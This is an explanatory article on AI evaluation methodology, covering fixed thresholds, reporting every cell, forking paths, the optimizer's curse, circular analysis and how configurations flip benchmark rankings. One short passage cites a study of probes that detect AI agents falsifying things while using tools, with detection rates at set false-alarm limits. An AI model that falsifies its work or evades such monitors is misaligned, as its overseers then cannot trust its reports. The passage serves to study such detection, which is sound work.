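# Fixing thresholds in advance and reporting every cell in AI evaluation studies

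## What are cells, screening thresholds and frozen criteria?

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks, score its answers, and draw a conclusion about what the model can do or tends to do. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a published collection of questions with a scoring method. Most evaluations compare several models on several tasks under several settings, so they produce many scores but only a few conclusions. Researchers must decide which scores to base those conclusions on and how high a score must be to count as success. If they decide after seeing the scores, the finding can result from their choices rather than from how the models performed.

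Researchers can guard against this in two ways. They can "freeze" the criteria, which means fixing them before the results exist. They can also publish a separate result for every combination of model, task and setting, instead of only an average over the combinations they chose to keep. In AI research, many of the papers that do these things are preprints from 2026, posted before peer review.

### The grid

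In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three chat models that anyone can download (Qwen, Mistral and Yi, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, social bias, implicit hate speech and the refusal of harmless requests. From each benchmark they drew a fixed sample of just under 300 items, where an item is one question with its answer key.

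Before giving a model an item, an evaluator has to choose a configuration, and Li and colleagues varied four parts of it. They used four prompt templates, from a bare question to an instruction to think step by step. They used three decoding settings, which control how random the choice of each next word is. They showed the model zero, three or five worked examples before the item. They scored the model either by having a script search its written reply for an answer or by computing which of the listed answers had the highest probability under the model.

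That makes 72 possible combinations. Li and colleagues never combined the probability method with random sampling, which removes 24 and leaves 48. One benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, allows only the probability method and so has 12. The other four have 48 each, which gives 204 results per model and 612 across the three models.

Each of those 612 results is a cell, which is one model's score, between 0 and 1, on one benchmark under one configuration. Each score pools nearly 300 items, but the cell is the finest level at which the study compares results. An aggregate is a single number computed across cells. For example, Qwen's mean over its 48 cells on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness benchmark, is 0.540, while the individual cells range from 0.140 to 0.693.

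### Screening and deciding

Evaluators use screening thresholds to decide which models, items, runs or cells to include in the analysis. They use decision thresholds to judge whether an included result counts as success, failure or neither.

Under the step-by-step template, Li and colleagues' script could not always find the answer in the reply, and the share of readable replies fell as low as 0.48 in one cell on ToxiGen, the hate-speech benchmark. So they screened the cells, recomputing their main results with only the 579 of 612 that had at least 95% readable replies. Their decision thresholds were pass marks of 0.5 and 0.7, given as examples of what an organisation might set when buying a model. Mistral's 48 scores on TruthfulQA range from 0.373 to 0.695, so it fails under every configuration at 0.7 but passes under half of them at 0.5.

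Decision thresholds and screening thresholds are easy to confuse because both are numbers compared with a score. Evaluators count a cell that misses a decision threshold as a failure, but they exclude a cell that misses a screening threshold, so it no longer counts against the claim. An evaluator who moves an awkward result from the failures to the exclusions therefore raises the average without any model doing better.

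Probe studies have the same two kinds of cut-off. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) to test what information they can read from them. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed six networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They kept each network's weights fixed, fed it labelled recordings, averaged the activations at each internal stage, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard classification method) to predict the label, which in one dataset was whether the person had Alzheimer's disease. When they compared internal stages, they screened cells by where the data came from rather than by any score. They kept 36 cells from three benchmarks they judged free of leakage, which here means test data that might have been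 used in a model's pretraining.

A probe outputs a graded score, so researchers also have to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on probes that detect when AI agents falsify things while using software tools. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe detects 56.8% of positive cases. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detects 18.9%. Both limits sound strict, but readers who see only one detection rate will get a very different impression of the probe depending on which one they see.

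Jeon and colleagues also needed a rule for deciding whether pretraining had helped a network. They trained each network in full from both its pretrained weights and random ones, and called the gain from pretraining clear only if its mean over five runs exceeded twice its standard deviation. Five of the 30 pairs of model and dataset met this threshold. They describe the rule as a heuristic, not a corrected statistical test, which seems right for five runs. They also released every cell, so readers can apply a stricter multiple.

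Studies should use the verdict "neither corroborated nor false" more often. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal geometry of Google's Gemma model, uses a materiality threshold, which is the smallest effect the researcher cares about. A prediction is corroborated if the whole confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) lies above the threshold, and false if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval straddles the threshold, the verdict is "inconclusive" and can't be reported as corroboration.

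### Four models, three reasonable screens

Screening out models can change a study's conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers want to know whether models abandon correct answers when a user pushes back. They test four models and measure each one's drop in accuracy. They will claim a general effect if the mean drop is at least 8 percentage points. They also ask control questions with no pushback, because a model that cannot answer those has few correct answers to abandon.

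| Model | Control score | Effect (points) | Screen at 80% | Screen at 75% | Screen at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 4 | in | in | in |
| B | 84% | 6 | in | in | in |
| C | 78% | 17 | out | in | in |
| D | 71% | 15 | out | out | in |
| Mean effect | | | 5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Claim (mean of at least 8) | | | fails | holds | holds |

A researcher could defend each cut-off in good faith, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them. Eighty per cent is a familiar standard of competence. Seventy-five per cent is halfway between chance and a perfect score if the questions have two options. Seventy per cent keeps all four models, which is useful because four is already a small sample.

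If the researchers froze the screen at 80% before testing, they have to report that the claim failed, even if they later notice that it would have passed at 75%. If they had frozen it at 75%, they would report a success. Freezing the threshold rules out the possibility that the researchers chose 75% because Model C's effect was 17, but it doesn't show that 80% is a better threshold than 75%.

Suppose they froze nothing but printed the whole table. A reader can work out that the claim holds only if the cut-off is 78% or lower, so the verdict depends on whether Model C belongs in the study. The reader can also see that the two models with the best control scores show effects of 4 and 6, while the two weaker models show 17 and 15. No model has an effect close to 9. Pushback may mostly affect weaker models, or weaker models may give unstable answers to everything. Either would be more interesting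 than the mean, which hides both possibilities.

Readers cannot tell from the table whether the researchers left out a fifth model they had tested, swapped a set of control questions for an easier one, or lowered the threshold for the mean effect from 10 (at which the 75% screen would have failed) to 8. To detect any of these, readers need a record from before the run. If the researchers freeze the screen but don't publish the table, readers learn that the mean was 9 and the claim held, but not that the result depended on one model.

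### What counts as frozen

A criterion is frozen if researchers set it in a dated record before the results it applies to exist and disclose any later change. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), which tests models that complete programs for computer-aided design, required a control model to pass a competence gate before the researchers could use its results to answer the study's question. The gate set a floor of 0.30 for adherence and a margin of 0.10 for executability. The researchers froze the protocol on July 7, 2026 and ran the control model's evaluations on July 8.

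*SafetyRepro* acknowledges that it fixed only some of its criteria in advance. It set the settings, the permitted combinations and the definitions of its measures beforehand, but chose the pass marks of 0.5 and 0.7 after seeing results. An appendix partly makes up for this by giving figures for pass marks of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

Freezing is always relative to particular results. In *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numeric values in Norwegian law, the researchers preregistered a second run after seeing how the first had gone. They kept the hypotheses and the items, changed the design, and chose the models by a criterion they had committed to beforehand. That plan was frozen with respect to the second run's answers but not the first's. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts a prediction as frozen if the researchers computed it from single models before they had any cross-model score for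 the new ones. In the Gemma study, the researchers fixed the rules before anyone inspected the measurements, which is a weaker condition than fixing them before the measurements were taken.

Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, so the definition allows changes that are disclosed. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lists three amendments to its plan. One was needed because a model provider rejected a planned setting, and another because the researchers found faults in the protocol and had to rerun part of the experiment. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) records three failed gates as failures, and its researchers dealt with them through written amendments instead of relabelling the results. Readers can judge changes like these only if researchers write them down.

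### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

The vocabulary for these practices comes mostly from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices about data, analysis and reporting that a study leaves open. One of their examples is a screening threshold. Psychologists who measure reaction times usually throw out responses that are too slow, but in roughly 30 articles that Simmons and colleagues checked, "too slow" could mean the slowest 2.5%, the slowest 10%, or anything beyond a limit that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the preferred result. In their simulations, four such freedoms together raised the rate of false findings from a nominal 5% to 61%.

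*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that choices that depend on the data can make a result unreliable even when the researcher is honest and runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken write a result as T(y; φ), where y is the data, φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons, and T is the resulting test. Someone who preregisters settles φ before seeing y. Someone who goes fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think the usual case is a researcher who runs a single analysis but lets the data guide the choices, so that the result is T(y; φ(y)). With different data, the same researcher would have made different choices, and the forking paths are the analyses that those choices could have led to.

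In the four-model example, an evaluator who expects the claim to hold might see a large effect in Model C, reread its control answers, find them sensible enough, and set the screen at 75%. She would then compute and report one mean, without ever trying 80%. But if Model C had shown an effect of 2 points, she might have found the same control answers too sloppy to include.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize a researcher for what she would have done with different data, because a p-value depends on it. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and that chance depends on how she would have analyzed other data. The four-model study has no p-value, so their argument does not apply directly. But readers still need to know how often a researcher working this way would report an effect where none exists, and they cannot estimate that without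 knowing what screen she would have used on other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem shrinks when effects are large and measurements are precise. If all four models had shown effects near 15, the choice of screen would not have mattered.

Evaluators of AI systems have many choices to make. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) lists the model, the prompt wording, the randomness settings, the policy on retries and the rules for reading replies. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, while another round of human participants costs far more. Ordinary benchmarking seems to leave more to choose than Vaccaro suggests. Vaccaro considers it less exposed because its test sets are fixed and its metrics are standard, but *SafetyRepro* has 48 configurations for most of its benchmarks,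 and Li and colleagues could trace every setting in them to existing practice.

### Preregistration, and where the practice comes from

Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting the data. It lets a reader tell confirmatory work, which tests a claim by rules fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for patterns worth testing later. The hunch that weaker models handle pushback worse is exploratory, because it came from looking at the table. To confirm it, the researchers would have to write down what "weaker" means and how large a difference they expect, and then test models they have not yet run. Preregistration still allows exploration, as Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) stressed in a look back at their earlier paper, but it stops people from presenting a hunch as a test.

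Medicine was the first field to adopt preregistration. Vaccaro notes that clinical trials had long required registration, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychology followed after 2011; Simmons and colleagues estimate that approximately none of its researchers were preregistering in 2010. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) then made the case for preregistration to machine-learning researchers, some of whom were already holding workshops that accepted only preregistered papers.

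No single text founded the practice of freezing thresholds and reporting every cell. The 2011 psychology paper comes fairly close. It told authors to report all experimental conditions, including the failures, and to show the result with any excluded observations put back. This is much the same as requiring Models C and D to appear in the table. But it asked authors to fix only the rule for when to stop collecting data in advance. Bell and Kampman recommended preregistration but observed that a preregistered analysis still follows only one of many possible sets of choices. Their remedy was the multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report them all.

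## How much can choosing criteria after the results distort a finding?

A researcher can mislead readers without altering any scores by looking at several results and publishing only the best, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it should. In simple cases, the size of this distortion can be calculated.

### Ten chances at a false positive

Suppose a new safety prompt has no effect on a model, and a researcher tests for an effect at the usual 5% significance level. She has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If she runs another test whose luck has nothing to do with the first one's, her chance of finding nothing both times is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Over ten such tests it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive. For k independent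 tests at significance level α, the chance is:

1 − (1 − α)^k

Tests on the same data are rarely independent, though. If the researcher scores the same 300 answers with two slightly different scripts, an unusual batch of answers will push both results in the same direction, so the second script adds little to her chance of a false positive. Ten identical tests would leave that chance at 5%, while ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would raise it to about 29%.

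Simmons and colleagues used simulations to measure how much choosing an analysis after seeing the results raises the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, usually with 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. In one simulation, the researcher had two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and could test either one or their average. The false-positive rate was 9.5%, about what two independent tests would give. Three independent tests would have given 14%.

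The other three freedoms they simulated also have fairly small effects on their own. Adding ten observations per condition when the first test fails raises the false-positive rate to 7.7%. The option to adjust for gender, or to test whether the effect differs by gender, raises it to 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three conditions raises it to 12.6%. A researcher with all four freedoms can combine them into as many as 72 possible analyses, which raises the rate to 61%. If those 72 tests were independent, the rate would be about 98%. Because they are correlated, it is lower, about the same as for 18 independent tests. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the four freedoms together still give a false positive 21.5% of the time.

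The standard correction for multiple tests is to make each one stricter, for example by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Simmons and colleagues rejected this as a general solution because nobody can say how many of the researchers' free choices contributed to a given finding. Researchers would also have to choose how to correct for each one, which would give them another free choice.

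### The song that made students younger

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support a claim that cannot be true. They had undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental called "Kalimba", then asked for their dates of birth. In a write-up that followed the normal standards of the time, they reported data from 20 students. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.040).

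Then they published the full version, which showed that they had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. They had checked for significance after roughly every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. They had also recorded ten other things, including the students' political orientation and their guess at which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and was far from significant (p = 0.33).

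The analysis in the short version was legitimate, and a reviewer would have had no reason to object to it. Father's age is a sensible thing to adjust for when comparing people's ages. But readers didn't know that the result depended on that adjustment, or that the researchers could have used other variables instead.

### The best of ten configurations

AI evaluators often report a score rather than a significance test, but choosing among scores causes a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator tests a model under ten equally good configurations, using 300 items for each. With unlimited items, the model would get 70% right under every configuration. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 300, or about 2.65 percentage points.

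The score of a configuration chosen beforehand is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores is too high on average because it came out on top through luck. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. With a standard deviation of 2.65 points, that is 4.1 points, so a model whose true score is 70% will appear to score about 74% on average.

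This is called the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, who studied it in business decisions. It is worst when the options are equally good. When one option really is better than the others, it is more likely to win on merit, so luck explains less of its score. In a correction they published in 2007, Smith and Winkler give figures for choosing among three options. If the options are equal, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and if they are two apart, it is 0.21. (Their original paper had the middle figure at 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

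The winner's curse is also weaker if the evaluator uses the same 300 items for every configuration, because the configurations then share some of the luck. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is 2.9 points too high instead of 4.1. Using 3,000 fresh items per configuration, rather than 300, reduces the excess from 4.1 points to 1.3.

### A pass mark of 73%

Now suppose the evaluator requires a score of at least 73% to call the model a success. The model's true score is still 70%, so it should fail. The pass mark is 3 points, or 1.13 standard errors, above the true score. About 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so a single run passes about 13% of the time.

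Each run therefore has about an 87% chance of failing, and ten independent runs have about a 25% chance of all failing (0.87^10). An evaluator who tries ten configurations and reports the best one will pass the model about 75% of the time.

| Independent tries | At least one false positive at the 5% level | Average excess of the best score | Best score reaches 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points | 13% |
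| 2 | 10% | 1.5 points | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.2 points | 34% |
| 5 | 23% | 3.1 points | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.1 points | 75% |
| 30 | 79% | 5.4 points | 98% |

(The last two columns assume a true score of 70%, 300 items per try and normally distributed errors.)

In this example, the model would pass 75% of the time even with the pass mark fixed in advance, because the evaluator is free to choose the configuration. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 47%, still far more than 13%.

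A reader can compensate for ten independent tries by demanding a higher score, but only if they know how many tries there were. The pass mark would have to be about 75.8% to bring the chance of passing back down to 13%.

*Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022), an economics discussion paper, mathematically models a researcher who sees the results, chooses which ones to show, and always wants the reader to accept the claim. If there are few results and they are easy to report, the reader can insist on enough successes, and no advance plan is necessary. If there are very many results, or reporting them is very difficult, no useful rule can control the reader's false-positive rate unless the researcher commits in advance to which results will count. Kasy and Spiess note that none of this would be necessary if the researcher and the reader wanted the same thing. That seems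 right for deliberate selection, but a researcher who shares the reader's goals can still fool herself.

### Why models that pass a screen do worse when retested

Screening thresholds cause the same kind of bias as picking the best score. Suppose a lab tests many models, all with a true score of 70%, on 300 items each, and keeps the ones that score at least 73%. About 13% of them pass, and their average score is 74.3%. If the lab retests the models that passed on 300 new items each, their average will be about 70%.

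Each score was part ability and part luck. The lab selected for both, but only the ability carries over to the new test, so the scores fall even though the models haven't got worse. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to become more active and the busy ones less active. This would happen even if the treatment did nothing, because some of the quiet neurons were only quiet by chance when the researchers first measured them.

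If the models really do differ in ability, the ones that pass will fall only part of the way back. Let σ be the standard error of a score and τ the standard deviation of the models' true scores. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a model's true score is:

average of all models + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (model's score − average of all models)

If τ and σ are both 2.65 points and the average is 70%, a model that scores 76% probably has a true score of about 73%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends shrinking estimates in this way before choosing among options. But the evaluator has to know roughly how much the true scores vary, and several commenters doubted that people would know this in practice.

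Testing the selected models on a fresh sample is simpler. Luck on the new items is independent of the luck that helped the models pass the screen, so it is as likely to lower their scores as to raise them. The average of the new scores is therefore unbiased, however the lab chose the models.

Fixing the cut-off in advance stops the lab from lowering it to 72% to let in a model it likes, but it doesn't remove the luck from the scores that passed. If the lab had written 73% into a dated plan a year earlier, the same models would have passed, and their average would still have been 74.3%.

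The four-model pushback study could have this problem even if the researchers fixed the screen in advance. Suppose they calculate each model's drop by subtracting its accuracy under pushback from its control score. A model that got lucky on the control questions is more likely to pass the screen, and its drop will look bigger than it really is. The screen therefore biases the result towards the claim, whatever threshold the researchers choose. They could avoid this by using one set of control questions to screen the models and another to measure the drop.

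### Decoding random numbers

Neuroscientists call this mistake "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They showed how it can distort results by running widely used analyses on data they knew contained no effect.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In some runs the people judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from the pattern of brain activity which judgment a person was making. They first selected the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to different conditions, using all the data, including the runs they would later use for testing. Then they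 trained the classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Its accuracy was above 90%, where guessing would give 50%.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. The test runs had helped to choose the voxels, so the selection favored voxels where the training and test data happened to agree. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer distinguish which judgment people were making, but it could still identify the category of object about 75% of the time. The original analysis had therefore made a real effect and a nonexistent one look equally strong. Researchers who train probes on language models run a similar risk if they use their test data to choose which layer to probe.

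In another demonstration, they simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, using a strict threshold that properly corrected for the number of voxels tested. They found the region. But when they used the same data to compare A with B, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations. The true difference was zero, so a correct test would have found a difference in about 5 of them. Some voxels around the edges of the region had passed the threshold because random noise had raised their response to A, and that noise also made A look stronger than B.

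Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 papers that used functional MRI (a type of scan that tracks brain activity) in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them. Another 20 didn't give enough information to tell. Some of the distortions may have been small, and some of the papers' main claims may not have depended on them, so the researchers did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

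One recommendation for brain-imaging studies is to report results for the whole brain where possible, with a correction for the number of tests, which avoids selection. Otherwise, researchers should select with one part of the data and test on another. This makes the results noisier because fewer items are left for testing. If an evaluator selects on half of 300 items and tests on the other half, the standard error of the final score rises from 2.65 to 3.7 points. Cross-validation, which repeats the split many times with different portions held out, recovers most of the lost precision, but only if the researchers redo the selection each time.

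### Many analysts, one dataset

The calculations above assume that the options differ only by luck, but real choices often change the true score. If one prompt template has a true score of 75% and the others 70%, the first will score about 75% again on a fresh sample. An evaluator who reports only that template gives an accurate number but omits that the model does worse with every other template.

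Researchers can measure how much such choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and the same question. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors (2026) did this for 100 published studies in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. They took one claim from each study and asked at least five analysts to test it in whatever way they thought best. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

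In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% the opposite effect. But analysts of the same claim often disagreed, and all of them supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. They agreed even less about the size of the effects. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% were within 0.20.

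Aczel and colleagues found no clear relationship between analysts' self-rated expertise and how often their results matched the original ones, so incompetence doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Larger samples didn't seem to help either, which makes sense if the results differed because of the analysts' choices rather than chance. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data, perhaps because experimenters control more of the conditions, which leaves analysts fewer decisions.

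The study may overstate or understate the problem. The analysts could see the original paper, which may have led them to use similar methods, but they may also have wanted to find something new. Some of the reanalyses may have been worse than the originals. Aczel and colleagues also left out studies whose data they couldn't obtain or whose published results had failed to reproduce in an earlier check.

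The original effects were also larger, with a median of 0.43 against 0.35 for the reanalyses. The optimizer's curse could explain this gap if the original researchers tended to choose analyses that gave strong results, but so could a bias towards small effects among the reanalysts. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce or remove the gap, though they didn't test this. They expect preregistration to do little about the disagreement between analysts, because a preregistered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses.

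In an earlier project, 46 teams analysed the same recordings of speech. The researchers who ran it concluded that a team could find evidence for or against the same prediction, depending on how it chose to measure the speech signal. Differences in AI evaluations can be just as large. In *SafetyRepro*, Qwen's TruthfulQA scores varied so much between configurations that chance could explain only a small part of the range.

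## How often do benchmark verdicts depend on the evaluator's choices?

The choice of configuration affected the order of the models as well as their scores. On all five of their benchmarks, Li and colleagues found at least one pair of models whose order changed between configurations. The choice can therefore matter even to someone who only wants to know which of two models is more truthful.

### Counting reversals

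Take two models, A and B, on one benchmark. Let N+ be the number of configurations under which A scores higher, N− the number under which B scores higher, and |C| the number of configurations in total. Li and colleagues define the flip rate as:

min(N+, N−) / |C|

This is the share of configurations that go against the more common verdict. It is 0 if no two configurations contradict each other, and it can't exceed 0.5. Ties count for neither model.

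On TruthfulQA, one pair of models has a flip rate of 0.479, because one model wins under only 23 of the 48 configurations. An evaluator who picked a configuration at random would contradict the majority result almost half the time. If the other model won the remaining 25, two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about 51% of the time (23 × 25 = 575 of the 1,128 possible pairs).

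For each benchmark, the table gives the flip rate for the pair of models that reversed most often, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared. The core set leaves out the step-by-step template and the more random of the two sampling settings, which have the least precedent on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate, all configurations | Rankings seen | Highest flip rate, core set | Rankings seen, core set |
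|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (23 of 48) | 5 | 0.407 (11 of 27) | 4 |
| BBQ | 0.438 (21 of 48) | 4 | 0.407 (11 of 27) | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 5 | 0.444 (12 of 27) | 4 |
| XSTest | 0.292 (14 of 48) | 6 | 0.333 (9 of 27) | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3 of 12) | 3 | 0 (0 of 9) | 2 |

XSTest measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and an evaluator could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models on it. One of the six appears only with the more random sampling, which the core set excludes, so the core set allows five. But narrowing the choices can make verdicts less stable, as on ToxiGen, where the core set has a higher flip rate than the full grid.

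It is easy to read too much into these figures. Each is the highest among three pairs of models, so it describes the worst case on that benchmark, not a typical comparison. The three models are also similar in size and ability. Their mean scores on ToxiGen are 0.757, 0.798 and 0.811, and models that close together swap places more easily. Finally, the flip rate counts any difference in score as a win, even one item out of 295.

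Li and colleagues checked whether the choice of items could explain the reversals by rerunning four TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets, each with 80% of the items. Scores typically moved by about 1.5 points between subsets, and each configuration ranked the models in the same order every time, apart from one tie. This is a weak test because the subsets overlapped heavily, but it does show how much rankings can differ between configurations. With the simplest prompt, no worked examples and no randomness, reading the answer from the model's written reply put Yi first and Qwen last, while scoring by probability put Mistral first and Yi last.

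### Passing and failing

The same kind of counting works for pass marks. Suppose a model passes under k of n configurations. Then k(n − k) pairs of configurations disagree about whether it passes, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If p is the share that pass, k/n, the rate of disagreement is:

2n/(n − 1) · p(1 − p)

At a pass mark of 0.5 on TruthfulQA, Mistral passes in 24 of the 48 configurations and fails in the other 24. As a result, 24 × 24 = 576 of the 1,128 pairs of configurations disagree, or 51.1%, which is the highest rate possible. At a pass mark of 0.7 on BBQ, Qwen's configurations split 20 to 28, and 49.6% of pairs disagree.

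The disagreement rate depends heavily on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.5, all three models pass ToxiGen under every configuration, so the rate is zero. At 0.8, Yi's rate is 50.3%. Someone who chose the pass mark after seeing the scores could therefore present Yi's ToxiGen result as stable or as highly dependent on the configuration.

Li and colleagues chose three things after seeing the results: their illustrative pass marks, which pairs of models to highlight, and which four configurations to use in an extra check on a very narrow set. They used their version-control system to save the rules they had fixed beforehand. They call this a "commit stamp" rather than preregistration because they did not file the rules with an outside registry.

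Li and colleagues also had to run the grid twice. A code review found eight bugs, the worst of which cut off the end of long prompts, including the question the model was supposed to answer. Fixing the bugs changed some cells' scores by as much as 51 points. Setting the grid in advance could not have prevented this, but they had kept all 612 of the old scores, so they could report the bugs' effect on each cell.

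### The same settings in three packages

Most evaluators use existing software instead of writing their own. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular packages with the same nominal settings (300 questions, no worked examples and no randomness). On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a spread of almost 22 points. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of almost 23 points.

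This comparison isn't like-for-like. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model gives to the full answers, while Inspect lists the answers as options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM uses another multiple-choice format. The packages also add their own formatting, and each draws its own 300 questions, which may differ. Li and colleagues couldn't measure how much each difference contributed without rewriting the tasks inside the packages.

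The 22 points show that readers can't reproduce a score from the model, the benchmark and the main settings alone. They also need the package, its version and the details of how it scores an answer. The 22 points don't show that any package is wrong.

### Anchoring and simulated voters

Researchers also use models as subjects in psychology experiments, where there is often no standard test to follow. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Her 2,430 specifications were every combination of nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers.

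For each model, she computed an index that is zero if the number has no effect on the estimate and positive if the estimate moves towards the number. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored from below zero, meaning their estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher who tested only one model could therefore have reported humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the model. A researcher who tested three models from different companies could, with some selections, have reported that the effect held across all three.

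Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and makes no claim about whether models really anchor. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences that researchers would want to know about, such as one model anchoring when another doesn't, or anchoring being stronger for some questions than for others. Other variation comes from researchers' own choices, such as the outlier rule. The full range from the lowest to the highest index combines both kinds of variation, and with 2,430 results, the two extremes will partly reflect chance.

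Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, found more stability when models stood in for survey respondents. They ran 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The specifications varied in features such as the model's assigned persona, the framing of the question and the number of examples. The gap between simulated partisans had the same direction in 95% of cases on two of the questions and 83% on the third.

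Researchers would usually have found the same party's supporters more in favor whichever choices they made, but the size of the gap was less reliable. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the models' partisan gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap in the real survey. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation in responses and the choice of model 6.5%, but on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most.

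### Scaffolds and stray votes

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a task over many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts and carries out its commands. The research organization Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Switching only the scaffold changed results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

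No scaffold is neutral. Using one standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it may not get the best performance from any of them. Tuning a scaffold to each model shows more of what the models can do, but differences in score then partly reflect the scaffolds. Epoch AI considers both approaches reasonable for different purposes, so two careful evaluators can publish different scores for the same model and both be right.

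For models with published weights, the choice of hosting company can also affect scores. Epoch AI ran the same models on the same science questions through different hosts and found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, which Epoch scored as failures. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so its scores at low, medium and high effort were the same. An evaluator could easily mistake these faults for weaknesses in the model.

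Some platforms rank models by having users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen, Dennis Wei and Tamara Broderick developed a method for finding the votes that most influence such a ranking. MIT News reported in February 2026 that removing two of more than 57,000 votes from one platform changed which model came first. On another platform, which used expert judges and better questions, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes.

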